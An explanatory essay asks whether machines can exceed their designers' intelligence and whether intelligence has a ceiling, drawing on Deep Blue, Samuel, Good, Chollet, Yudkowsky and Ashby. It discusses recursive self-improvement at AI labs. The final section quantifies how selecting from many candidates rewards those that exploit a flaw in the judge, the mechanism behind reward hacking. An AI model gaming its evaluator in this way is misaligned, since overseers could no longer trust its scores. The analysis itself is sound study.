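# Can machines become more intelligent than the people who build them, and is there a maximum?

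## The two questions and what they ask

Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether machines could become more intelligent than humans. The argument involves two separate questions. The first is whether people can build something more intelligent than themselves, given that they cannot conceive of what lies beyond their own understanding. The second is whether machine intelligence has a maximum and, if so, how that maximum would compare with everything humans can do together.

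IBM's chess computer Deep Blue raises both questions. In February 1996 it won the first game of a six-game match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. Three weeks later, for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the journalist John Horgan asked the team that built it whether any of them had ever beaten the machine. Joseph Hoane, a programmer, replied that any cheap commercial program could "thrash" him. He had seen Murray Campbell, the team's best player, beat Deep Blue's predecessor only once. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed that predecessor, was not a strong player either. According to Illumin, a student magazine at the University of Southern California, Kasparov asked Hsu after losing the first game where he had gone wrong, and Hsu had no idea.

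People who played chess far below Kasparov's level built a machine that beat him in a game. The first question is whether the same can happen with intelligence as a whole. The creator limit is the claim that no system is ever more intelligent than its designer.

Horgan also asked the team whether there are upper bounds to what computers can do. Campbell mentioned the size of the electron and the speed of light. Chung-Jen Tan, the team's manager, thought that software would also keep improving and that it was hard to say where the limit would be. They were talking about a ceiling, the best result that any system could achieve on a stated task with stated resources, which doesn't depend on how well Campbell or Tan played chess. Some ceilings are low. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever do better than a draw against a careful opponent.

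A machine might therefore become more intelligent than its makers and still reach a maximum. But if the creator limit holds, the second question loses most of its practical interest, because machines would stop at their designers' level wherever the maximum was.

### Intelligence as performance

For both questions, intelligence means the ability to perform well across many tasks and environments. This definition leaves open whether a system is conscious. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour alone, arguing that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

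Performance across many tasks does not always reduce to one number. Suppose a machine scores 9 out of 10 on calculation and 3 on judgement, while a person scores 5 and 6. The machine's average is 6 and the person's is 5.5. If judgement counts twice, the machine drops to 5 and the person rises to about 5.7, and neither weighting is the true one. Campbell described the 1996 match in similar terms, saying that the computer had its power of calculation, Kasparov had intuition and understanding, and nobody on the team knew beforehand how the two would match up. Chalmers concedes that his argument assumes there is a measure that assigns a value to any system, and that a critic could deny this. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal measure that fixes the weights by a mathematical rule.

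A system that is ahead on nearly every task comes out ahead under nearly any weighting, which partly avoids the difficulty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accordingly defines superintelligence broadly, in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) quotes, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* separates this from what Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence, which vastly surpasses people in one field and is of no use outside it. A chess program can at most be domain-specific, so chess can refute the creator limit only for a single skill.

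### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three ways a machine might exceed a person. A speed superintelligence does the same thinking as a human mind, but much faster. Bostrom's example, reproduced in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a computer simulation of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

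A collective superintelligence gets its advantage from the number of its members and how they are organised. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, reviewing the book in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, gives the example of a team of Einsteins. Such teams don't occur naturally, but software can be copied, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows for a single superintelligence made up of millions of instances of one system running in parallel.

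Quality superiority means thinking better with the same speed and number of minds. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, which summarises Bostrom's chapter, explains it by comparing humans with other animals. A troop of chimpanzees would not work out long division even if given a century.

These advantages help with different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed needs a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Adding people helps when a job can be split into parts, but they have to spend effort communicating. Bostrom also thinks any one of the three advantages could eventually lead to the other two, for instance because a fast mind has time to invent a better one.

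How much the Deep Blue case proves depends on which of these advantages counts. Chalmers stipulates that more speed alone is no increase in intelligence. Campbell estimated that the search behind Deep Blue's play covered about 20 billion moves. A person checking one position every second would need more than 600 years to check them all. A defender of the creator limit can reply that Deep Blue did nothing its makers could not have done in principle, given enough paper and time. This reply fails if intelligence is defined by performance, since a player who took 600 years to move would lose the game. But it does point to the harder version of the first question, which is whether designers can build something that thinks better than they do at the same speed. That is much more contentious than whether they can build something faster, which few people doubt.

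### More intelligent than whom?

"More intelligent than humans" can mean more intelligent than the designer, than the best human in a field, or than humanity working together.

Outplaying the designer is the easiest standard to meet, at least in chess, but it is not clear-cut because Deep Blue was designed by a group. Illumin reports that IBM recruited the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, consulted many other top players and drew on a large database of grandmaster games. Part of the machine's strategy thus came from people who played far better than Hsu. A strict test would match Deep Blue against the strongest contributor, and beating Hoane would not count for much. A biographical entry, *Hsu, Feng-Hsiung 1959-*, cites a review of Hsu's memoir in which he calls the eventual victory one of "man-as-toolmaker" over "man-as-performer". He may be right about who deserves the credit, but the tool could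 still outplay everyone who made it.

Against the best human in the field, Deep Blue failed in 1996 and succeeded in 1997, when it won the rematch.

The highest bar is the human collective, which *From AGI to ASI* defines as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire population could hypothetically achieve, either through its best individual or through a group of the optimal size. A machine that loses to the best individual therefore also loses to the collective. In 1996, for example, Deep Blue could beat its programmers but fell short of the collective.

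*Superminds Test* (2026), a study of large societies of AI agents, gives a minimal condition for collective intelligence: when members exchange information under some arrangement, the group must produce a better result on a problem than any member achieves alone. Adding members does not guarantee this, since a thousand agents that never read each other's work are still a thousand separate individuals. The size of the group's advantage over its best member also varies with the task. The two are about level at adding up a column of figures but very far apart at designing an airliner, which no single engineer could do.

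Writers often leave it unclear which comparison they mean. For example, "superforecaster-level" is a common label for systems that predict world events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that it can refer to the top individual forecasters or to the pooled predictions of many experts. A system might match the top individuals but not the pooled predictions.

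*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make the comparison with groups exact. It sorts tasks into families and, in each one, compares the machine with an ensemble of human experts working under identical constraints. The machine's margin in a family is its average lead over the experts divided by the standard error of that lead, and a margin of 2 or more might count as surpassing them. Superintelligence requires, among other things, such a margin in every family tested. This fits the point about profiles, because a brilliant result in one family cannot make up for a poor one in another. But the margin measures how certain the lead is and is a poor guide to its size. Suppose the machine leads by an average of 1 point, and the gap typically varies by 10 points from task to task. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 2 points and the margin is 0.5, which fails.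 With 900 tasks, the standard error falls to a third of a point and the margin is 3, which passes even though the lead is the same. A pass would therefore not show that a machine *far* exceeds the experts.

### Writing a behaviour and training one

A programmer can give a machine its behaviour in two ways. One is to write the rules by hand, such as a rule that a chess program subtracts points when the king is exposed. The other is to set up a process that produces the behaviour, without knowing in advance what the result will be. "Designer" covers programmers who work in either way, so the creator limit is a claim about both.

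Deep Blue relied heavily on the first method, but its builders wrote rules for searching and scoring, not the moves themselves. Campbell found it hard to explain afterwards why the machine had played as it did.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who also worked at IBM, had tried the second method decades earlier. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions as a weighted sum of features of the board. Samuel gave it the rules, an indication of what to aim for, and a redundant and incomplete list of features that he thought were relevant. He did not give it the correct weights, or even say whether a given feature was good or bad. In 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it.

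Samuel still set the goal himself, fixing by hand the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He observed that if the rule were reversed, the program would try to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at "give-away" checkers. Several of his early attempts at learning failed because he had not handled the direction of the goal properly.

Modern language models take this division of labour much further. Engineers start with a neural network, in effect a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are random at first. They feed it text and have it assign a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to fragments of words). If the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the network gives "France" a probability of 0.2, a standard measure of its error is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 1.61. If it had given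 "France" 0.9, the error would have been about 0.11. The training program uses calculus to find which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, then moves all the weights a tiny step that way. It repeats this over trillions of words. Grammar, facts and patterns of argument all help predict text, so the weights come to encode a good deal of each.

A later stage resembles Samuel's method more closely. Engineers give the model problems to solve, let it make many attempts, and score the results, for example with human ratings or a program that checks whether an answer is correct. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

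The engineers choose the network, the data, the measure of error and the way of scoring, but they do not set the billions of weights one by one. They find out what the finished model can do largely by testing it. This matters for the creator limit because someone who writes a rule by hand has to know the rule, while someone who trains a model needs a way to tell better results from worse ones, which may or may not be easier to have.

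### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In 1951, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The version of this idea that shaped later debate came from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

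Good compares the machine with the best individual human in each field, not with people working together. This leaves a gap in his argument, because large organisations design computers, and a machine that outdoes every individual engineer might not outdo ten thousand of them in a well-run company. To close the gap, either the machine must be better at designing computers than such a company, or there must be enough copies of it to form a company of their own.

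In Chalmers's version of the argument, a machine more intelligent than people is also better at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Because people designed the first machine, the machine it designs can be more intelligent than it is, and similar reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers expects the laws of physics to stop the sequence somewhere, but he thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near that limit. Good did not try to describe the machines that other machines would design, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

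The sequence also needs a first machine. Good believed that people would have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design it. In his argument for the explosion, he assumes that the ultraintelligent machine already exists, and Chalmers notes that the premise that there will be a machine more intelligent than humans needs separate support. Someone who accepts the creator limit can grant every later step and still deny that people could ever build the first machine.

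## The argument that a product cannot exceed its maker

Defenders of the creator limit have given three arguments for it, based on a principle about causes, the way programming works, and the historical record. Each argument fails at a different step, which is easier to see when its premises are listed.

### The causal principle

In the Third Meditation (1641), René Descartes argued that the total cause of a thing must have at least as much reality as the thing itself. He was trying to prove that God exists. He found in his mind the idea of an infinite being and reasoned that a finite mind could not have been its source. Descartes was not discussing machines, but his principle suggests an argument about them:

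1. A cause must contain at least as much of any perfection as its effect does.
2. Intelligence is a perfection.
3. The designer is the cause of the machine.
4. Therefore the machine cannot have more intelligence than the designer.

Descartes might not have accepted the first premise in this form. He ranked reality in three levels: properties such as shape, finite things that have properties, and an infinite being. A person and a machine much cleverer than any person would both be finite things, so the ranking does not rule out a person making such a machine. But he also wrote that only something at least as perfect as heat can make a cold object hot. This example applies the principle to each quality separately, as a supporter of the creator limit has to do.

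The premise then has everyday counterexamples. A crane lifts far more than the people who built it could, and a telescope shows stars that its maker cannot see with the naked eye. A defender can answer that intelligence differs from strength and eyesight, but would need a separate argument for this, since a general principle about causes no longer supports it. The premise also assumes that a single scale can measure the intelligence of both maker and machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject such a scale and expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others. If they are right, the claim that a maker must have "at least as much" intelligence as its product has no clear meaning.

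Descartes published his book together with objections from other scholars, some of whom cited flies as a counterexample. People then believed that flies grew out of sun, rain and earth, none of which is alive, so flies seemed to have something their causes lacked. Descartes replied that flies have no perfection that lifeless matter lacks or, if they do, that sun, rain and earth are not their whole cause. The biology was wrong, but evolution provides a version of the same objection that is harder to answer.

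Natural selection has no intelligence, yet it produced human intelligence. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variations, and the variations that help with survival and reproduction become more common. Over more than three billion years, this process led from single cells to people without a plan or any understanding of how a brain works.

Evolution also undermines the design argument for God's existence, which applies a similar principle in reverse. William Paley argued in *Natural Theology* (1802) that someone who finds a watch will infer a watchmaker, and that living bodies show at least as much contrivance as a watch. His inference requires that only a mind can produce such contrivance. David Hume had questioned this before the theory of natural selection existed. A character in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779) imagines admiring the carpenter of a fine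 ship, then finding "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved over many ages of trial and error.

The religious belief that God guided evolution does not support the creator limit. If it is true, the total cause of human intelligence did include a greater intelligence, but God would also be part of the total cause of whatever people make, so the principle would allow a machine of any intelligence. The third premise has the same weakness without theology, because a designer is never the total cause of a machine, which also depends on earlier inventors, the data and the laws of physics.

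Evolution removes the reason for thinking that intelligence can come only from something at least as intelligent. It does not by itself refute the creator limit, because evolution is not a designer. But people can deliberately set up similar processes, and in the 1950s the cyberneticist Ross Ashby saw these as a way for a designer to produce more than he could specify.

### A machine does only what it is told

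The next version concerns computers in particular. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had planned but never finished. In Note G she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned her remark into a general argument:

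1. A machine does only what its programmer tells it to do.
2. A programmer can tell a machine to do only what he or she knows how to do.
3. Therefore a machine cannot do anything that its programmer does not know how to do.

The second premise is mistaken because knowing how to program a machine to do something is different from knowing how to do it yourself. A beginner can write a short program that lists all 664,579 prime numbers below ten million. She knows what a prime number is and how to test for one, but she doesn't know the list and would need years to work it out by hand. Similarly, Deep Blue's programmers knew how to program a search through chess positions without knowing how to beat Kasparov.

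Alan Turing replied to Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own mind and was no credit to the machine. That objection has some force, since a faulty calculator is surprising too. Turing's better argument was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means immediately knowing all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what follows from them.

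Turing also proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it. For a machine of this kind, the first premise is true only in a limited sense, because the programmer specifies how the machine learns, but what it learns depends on its experience. Turing asked whether anyone could be certain that their original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Students sometimes surpass their teachers, so being taught does not by itself prevent a learner from surpassing the teacher.

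Ten years later the argument came up again in the journal *Science*, over the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, opened the exchange with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that the public was wrong to believe that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it.

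Wiener's main evidence was that checkers programs that learned could defeat their programmers. People who had played against them saw originality in their tactics and even in how they weighted different features of a position. He acknowledged that the programs were clumsy in the endgame, where they kept using their earlier strategy. He also allowed that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they can build, but added that this understanding might take years or even generations and come long after the machine had finished its task.

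Samuel disagreed with this use of his work. In a reply excerpted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He had not changed his mind two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 paper.

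Samuel's claim was about will and intention. He cannot have meant that a program never plays better than its programmer, since he had reported that his own program could learn to do so. Wiener's claim was mostly about performance and control. The two claims are compatible on performance, because the program played toward the goal Samuel had given it and did so better than he could. The creator limit, as defined here, concerns only performance.

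Much of the dispute turns on what "put in" means. If a programmer puts in everything that follows from the rules, then the beginner put in all 664,579 primes, and Samuel's statement is true but sets no limit on what a machine can achieve. If she puts in only what she has in mind, the statement is false of Samuel's own program. (Some critics measure what goes in and what comes out in bits, which makes the claim precise and calls for a different reply.)

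Checkers is a modest example, but it is enough to refute the instruction argument. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that Samuel's program never lived up to its publicity and left the false impression that checkers was a solved game.

### The argument from the record

Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* on 27 November 2017. He did not appeal to a law of causes or to the nature of programming. His argument was inductive, and its main steps are these:

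1. Billions of people have lived, and none of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than their own.
2. What so many individuals have failed to do, no individual mind can do.
3. A superhuman AI would be an individual mind.
4. Therefore a superhuman AI could not, on its own, design an intelligence greater than itself.

Chollet argues against Good's intelligence explosion, which is a narrower claim than the creator limit. He thinks people may eventually build artificial brains more intelligent than any single human, but he considers their designer to be civilisation, meaning billions of brains working over thousands of years, along with their books, mathematics and computers.

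The argument is based on Chollet's view that intelligence emerges from a brain, a body and an environment together. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he objects to treating it as a property of a brain in isolation, the way height is a property of a building. Many people may be as gifted as Einstein but never meet a problem that would show it, and Einstein himself might have remained a patent clerk. The essay adds that children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence. If the brain seldom holds people back, a better brain alone will not achieve much more.

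The billions of people in the first premise add little support to it, because hardly any of them tried to build an intelligent machine. Electronic computers have existed only since the 1940s. In 1902 the same reasoning would have implied that nobody could build a powered aeroplane, but the Wright brothers flew one the next year. The word "alone" also makes the premise almost trivially true. Even Samuel, who wrote his program himself, ran it on a computer that many other people had designed. The premise may therefore reflect how people make complicated things more than any special difficulty in making intelligent ones.

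Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of the intelligence explosion, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2017). He asked why Chollet's arguments would not also have ruled out humans greatly surpassing chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies and environments, and the cleverest of them do not build rockets. Someone who had studied only chimpanzees might have wrongly concluded that a better brain would make little difference.

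Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans counts against the claim that intelligence far above the human level is impossible or useless. It is less effective against the claim that designers cannot make something more intelligent than themselves, because Chollet could accept the comparison and still reply that evolution, not chimpanzees, produced humans. Answering that objection requires the further point that people can also set up processes that produce what they could not plan. Yudkowsky observes that designers have options that evolution lacks. Natural selection never produced animals with steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small improvements leads to them, but engineers routinely use steel and wheels.

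Yudkowsky also argues that the best human performance is no guide to the best possible performance. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, nor ten thousand times faster. Sexual reproduction also keeps people similar in design. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten, too few for selection to favour the parts strongly. Complex machinery therefore tends to be shared by a whole species, and geniuses are variations on the same design. Yudkowsky's example of a machine outside the human range is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed every human player. The example covers only one game, but it refutes the general rule that machines cannot exceed the best human performance.

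The reply also disputes the idea that civilisation always outdoes a single agent. If no single agent could get much further on a problem than civilisation had, Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion at a game that people had studied for centuries. MIRI adds the case of Kasparov versus the World, in which Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. This shows that a large group can combine its members' abilities badly, at least at chess, but not that one mind could outdo a civilisation at building computers, where people divide the work among specialists and can test the parts separately. Kasparov also had civilisation's help, since he had learned from other people's games.

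Chollet's third premise is the weakest, because the line between an individual and a group is unclear for software. Yudkowsky writes that it matters little whether we describe a computing system as one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaves coherently. A company could run thousands of copies of one program, give them different parts of a design, and let them use every book and tool that human engineers use. If Chollet is right that groups succeed where individuals fail, the copies would have a group's advantage.

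### Exceeding the designer and doing it quickly

Much of the exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky is about how fast machines would improve, which is a separate question from whether they can exceed their designers. If each machine designed a successor only 1 per cent better than itself, by whatever measure, the seventieth successor would be twice as good as the first machine. At one machine every ten years, this would take seven centuries. Improvement that slow would not be an explosion, but the claim that a product cannot exceed its maker would still be false at every step.

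In AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet compares self-improving AI to science, which is also self-improving because it improves the tools that scientists use. He argues that science's output has grown only linearly while its consumption of people and money has grown exponentially. Experts rated the significance of past discoveries in work by Michael Nielsen that he cites, and the ratings stayed roughly flat over time. Chollet thinks this is because the easy discoveries are made first and larger communities spend more effort on communication. He expects self-improving AI to meet the same friction, though he calls this an intuition and says he is not trying to prove anything.

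Yudkowsky replies that world economic output has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks, and that human institutions do science badly. He also guesses that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress only fiftyfold, which would still be a great deal. None of these replies bears on the creator limit, and neither does a more recent estimate by the futurist Ramez Naam. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, though he still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies.

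The Decoder reported in 2025 that Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, aims to build systems that learn from experience to handle entirely new problems and so speed up science. Chollet has also moved towards a different argument for a limit. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes a post in which Chollet describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Chollet compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where further work changes little once the ball is nearly round. Towell reads him as saying that humans are already close to the bound.

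This ceiling would apply to every product, whoever designed it, so it doesn't support the idea that the designer sets the limit. It also concerns a narrower sense of intelligence than performance across many tasks. Chollet treats speed, working memory and recall as advantages separate from intelligence, and thinks people can mostly get them from external tools. Towell objects that a notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still can't think about the relations among all of them at once. His example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among very many parts. Towell's account of human working memory is speculative, but AlphaFold's success suggests that a system can far exceed people at an important task whether or not it learns more efficiently than they do.

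### What an individual cannot do alone

Chollet's argument survives only as a claim about individuals. Perhaps no single person, starting without other people's tools and knowledge, could design something more intelligent than themselves. Nobody has done so, and it would take so much work that plausibly nobody could. But this sets no limit on what a group can design, and Chollet does not say that it does. Hume's carpenter, for example, built a sound ship that he could not have invented himself.

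AI companies already work as groups that include machines. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but that no AI system can yet design and build its successor without significant human involvement. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (November 2026) describes an assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figure. Even a much smaller contribution from AI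 would make it hard to say which individual designed the next model, or whose intelligence is supposed to limit it.

The remaining claim also does not limit a process whose result nobody planned. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone in 1517. They could not tell from the design that it would work, because they would not know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure, but once it was running they could feel the room getting cooler.

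## How a weaker designer can select a stronger design

Someone who can feel a room getting cooler can choose the better of two air conditioners without knowing how either works. Ross Ashby applied the same idea to chess. In 1952, at one of the interdisciplinary Macy conferences on feedback and communication, he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer.

### Ashby's chess player

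Ashby set aside machines that win by brute calculation, because no one would be surprised that a machine could examine more positions than a person. He wanted a machine that would look no further ahead than its designer and win by judging positions better.

If a designer gives a chess machine judgement by writing rules for it, the rules are only as good as his own chess. A mediocre player might write "never give up the queen for a lesser piece". This rule works well in most games, but it excludes the queen sacrifices with which masters sometimes win. He cannot fix the list by removing the bad rules, because he does not know which ones they are.

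Ashby therefore generated the rules by random variation, which does not depend on the designer's opinions. The machine plays with a set of rules, tends to keep them when it wins, and changes them at random when it loses. Over many games, the rules that survive are the ones that win, and they may include some that the designer would have rejected. This is selection, the process of generating many candidates and keeping those that score best on a test. Whatever determines the score is called the judge, which in this case is the result of the game.

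A single game is weak evidence of whether a new rule helps. If the rule raises the machine's chance of winning from 50 to 51 per cent, it takes about 10,000 games before the improvement is twice as large as the typical effect of luck. No person would play that many games to test a rule, but a machine can, and nobody has to understand why the rule works.

Two engineers at the conference objected. Julian Bigelow, who had worked with Norbert Wiener, said that noise adds no information. He was right about the noise, since a random rule is more likely to be bad than good and a machine that only produced random rules would learn nothing. But Ashby's machine also receives the results of its games. If there are no draws, each result supplies at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, and 10,000 games can supply up to 10,000 bits that the designer never had.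 (A stricter form of the objection concerns the length of the machine's program and needs separate treatment.)

Ashby published a paper on the same question that year. The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that reprints some of his work, summarises the paper's conclusion that a machine that uses information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer put in. Its true designer is then the person together with the environment. A defender of the creator limit could count the environment as part of the designer, but the limit would then no longer restrict what people can build.

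Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer at MIT, objected that random search is no better than systematic search. In simple cases it is worse. Ashby's textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) includes an exercise about finding one particular card in a shuffled pack. Turning over the cards one by one takes 26.5 attempts on average, while putting each wrong card back and reshuffling takes 52, because the searcher can draw the same wrong card again.

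Ashby could concede this without giving up his main claim. A machine that tested every possible set of rules in play, in a fixed order, would also end up with rules better than its designer's. The order only has to be independent of the designer's ideas about good chess. The textbook defines randomness in this way, as a lack of correlation with the system under study, and says that the digits of π would often suffice.

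Bigelow also doubted that calculation and strategy were separate, and results from later chess programs support him. Beal and Smith (1994) had a program look ahead and assign random scores to the positions it reached. With a lookahead of one move it played at random, but it became much stronger as the lookahead deepened. This is probably because a player with more available moves has more random scores to choose from, and the highest of many scores is usually higher than the highest of a few. The search therefore favours positions that leave a player plenty of options, which tend to be good positions, even though nobody wrote a rule to favour them.

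Monte Carlo programs get judgement from calculation more directly. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* explains that they play out many games from a position, using random or roughly chosen moves, and favour the move that tends to lead to more wins. Ashby's distinction between calculating and judging is therefore hard to draw, which makes the designer's task easier, because a machine that calculates may acquire judgement its designer lacks.

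### Intelligence as selection

In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), which the same chapter reprints, Ashby extended the argument from chess to problems in general. He thought that producing answers was easy, and gave the example of a child who doodles the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of its 13 symbols could have been any of 50, 73 bits are enough to specify the equation. Ashby calculated that the collisions of molecules in one cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, produce it more than 100,000 times a second. They also produce every false equation of the same length. A child who learns mathematics becomes "not more but less productive", in Ashby's words, because the child stops writing the false ones.

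*An Introduction to Cybernetics* suggests that intelligence might be the same thing as "power of appropriate selection". Many intelligence tests fit this description, because a child taking one has to pick the right word or path from all the possible ones.

Ashby then considered a critic's objection that a device can do no more than its designer because it "can select only what he has made it to select". He compared this to a medieval engineer's argument that no machine can amplify a man's power, since a lever never gives out more work than the man puts in. But a stoker can keep a whole factory running by shoveling coal into a furnace. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because he supplies the little energy needed to move the coal and the burning coal supplies the rest.

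Selection can also happen in two stages. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve then removes the stones from the soil, so his choice determines which stones come out. In another of Ashby's examples, a man who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice when he decides to telephone Green. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a choice of 15.6 bits.

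The telephone example shows that selection can be amplified, but it doesn't show that intelligence can. Finding Green takes no intelligence, because the directory is in alphabetical order. The secretary can finish the job only because the man has described what he wants in a form she can check. When the task is to find a good economic policy or a strong chess move, describing the goal that way may take most of the effort.

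Ashby admitted that his amplifier does not create something from nothing. The designer is "robbing some easily available and abundant source", as a crane operator does when he draws on coal or oil. The textbook gives figures for a thermostat that corrects the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day, making 36,500 choices between heating and cooling in a year. If designing it took 1,000 bits of choice, it has multiplied the designer's effort by about 36. The rest comes from the thermometer's measurements of the water.

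Ashby had also built a machine, the Homeostat, that found its own settings. It had four linked boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to stay in the centre. When a disturbance pushed the needles away, the machine tried new internal settings from about 300,000 combinations, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers, until the needles settled again. He didn't know in advance which combination would work. The Homeostat was far from intelligent, but it shows that a designer can specify a result without specifying how to reach it.

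Time is a serious difficulty. A design with 1,000 parts and 100 options for each part has 100 to the power of 1,000 possible combinations, too many for any computer to test. If the designer can judge each part separately, 100,000 trials are enough, and at one a second they take little more than a day. Searching is also easier when small changes to a design cause small changes in its quality, because the search can then proceed by gradual improvement. Ashby thought chess was unusually hard in this respect, since moving a rook one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

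### A judge that makes mistakes

In Ashby's examples, the judge is always right. A person choosing among designs better than his own will often be wrong, but a simple calculation shows that he can still gain a great deal.

Suppose the candidates' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The judge's scores correlate with true quality at r, where 1 means a perfect judge and 0 a useless one. If the scores are normal too, a candidate that scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality of r × s. The designer keeps the highest scorer out of N candidates, so the winner's expected quality is r times the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution.

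| Candidates (N) | Expected quality, r = 1 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.65 | 2.43 | 1.22 |

If the designer's own best work would rate 2 on this scale, the design picked from 1,000 candidates by a judge with r = 0.5 would be expected to fall short, at 1.62. Picking from a million candidates raises the expected rating to 2.43, which is better than the designer's own best. A judge with r = 0.75 gets the same 2.43 from only 1,000 candidates. Averaging the scores of four independent judges with r = 0.5 would work about as well, because their errors would partly cancel out. The designer would then need 4,000 judgements instead of a million.

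These figures depend heavily on the kind of errors the judge makes. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent error. With r = 0.5 and a million candidates, the winner appears on average to be 9.72 standard deviations better than the average candidate. Of this, 2.43 is quality and 7.29 is error, because picking the top scorer selects for whatever raises scores, including the judge's mistakes.

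As long as the errors follow a bell curve, more candidates still help. But suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the judge and scores 20, whatever its quality. A batch of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including such a candidate, so the expected gain falls only from 1.62 to about 1.47. A batch of a million contains about 100 of them, and one will almost certainly be selected. If the flaw has nothing to do with quality, the expected gain is then zero. The larger batch gives a worse result, although the correlation between score and quality across all the candidates would still round to 0.50.

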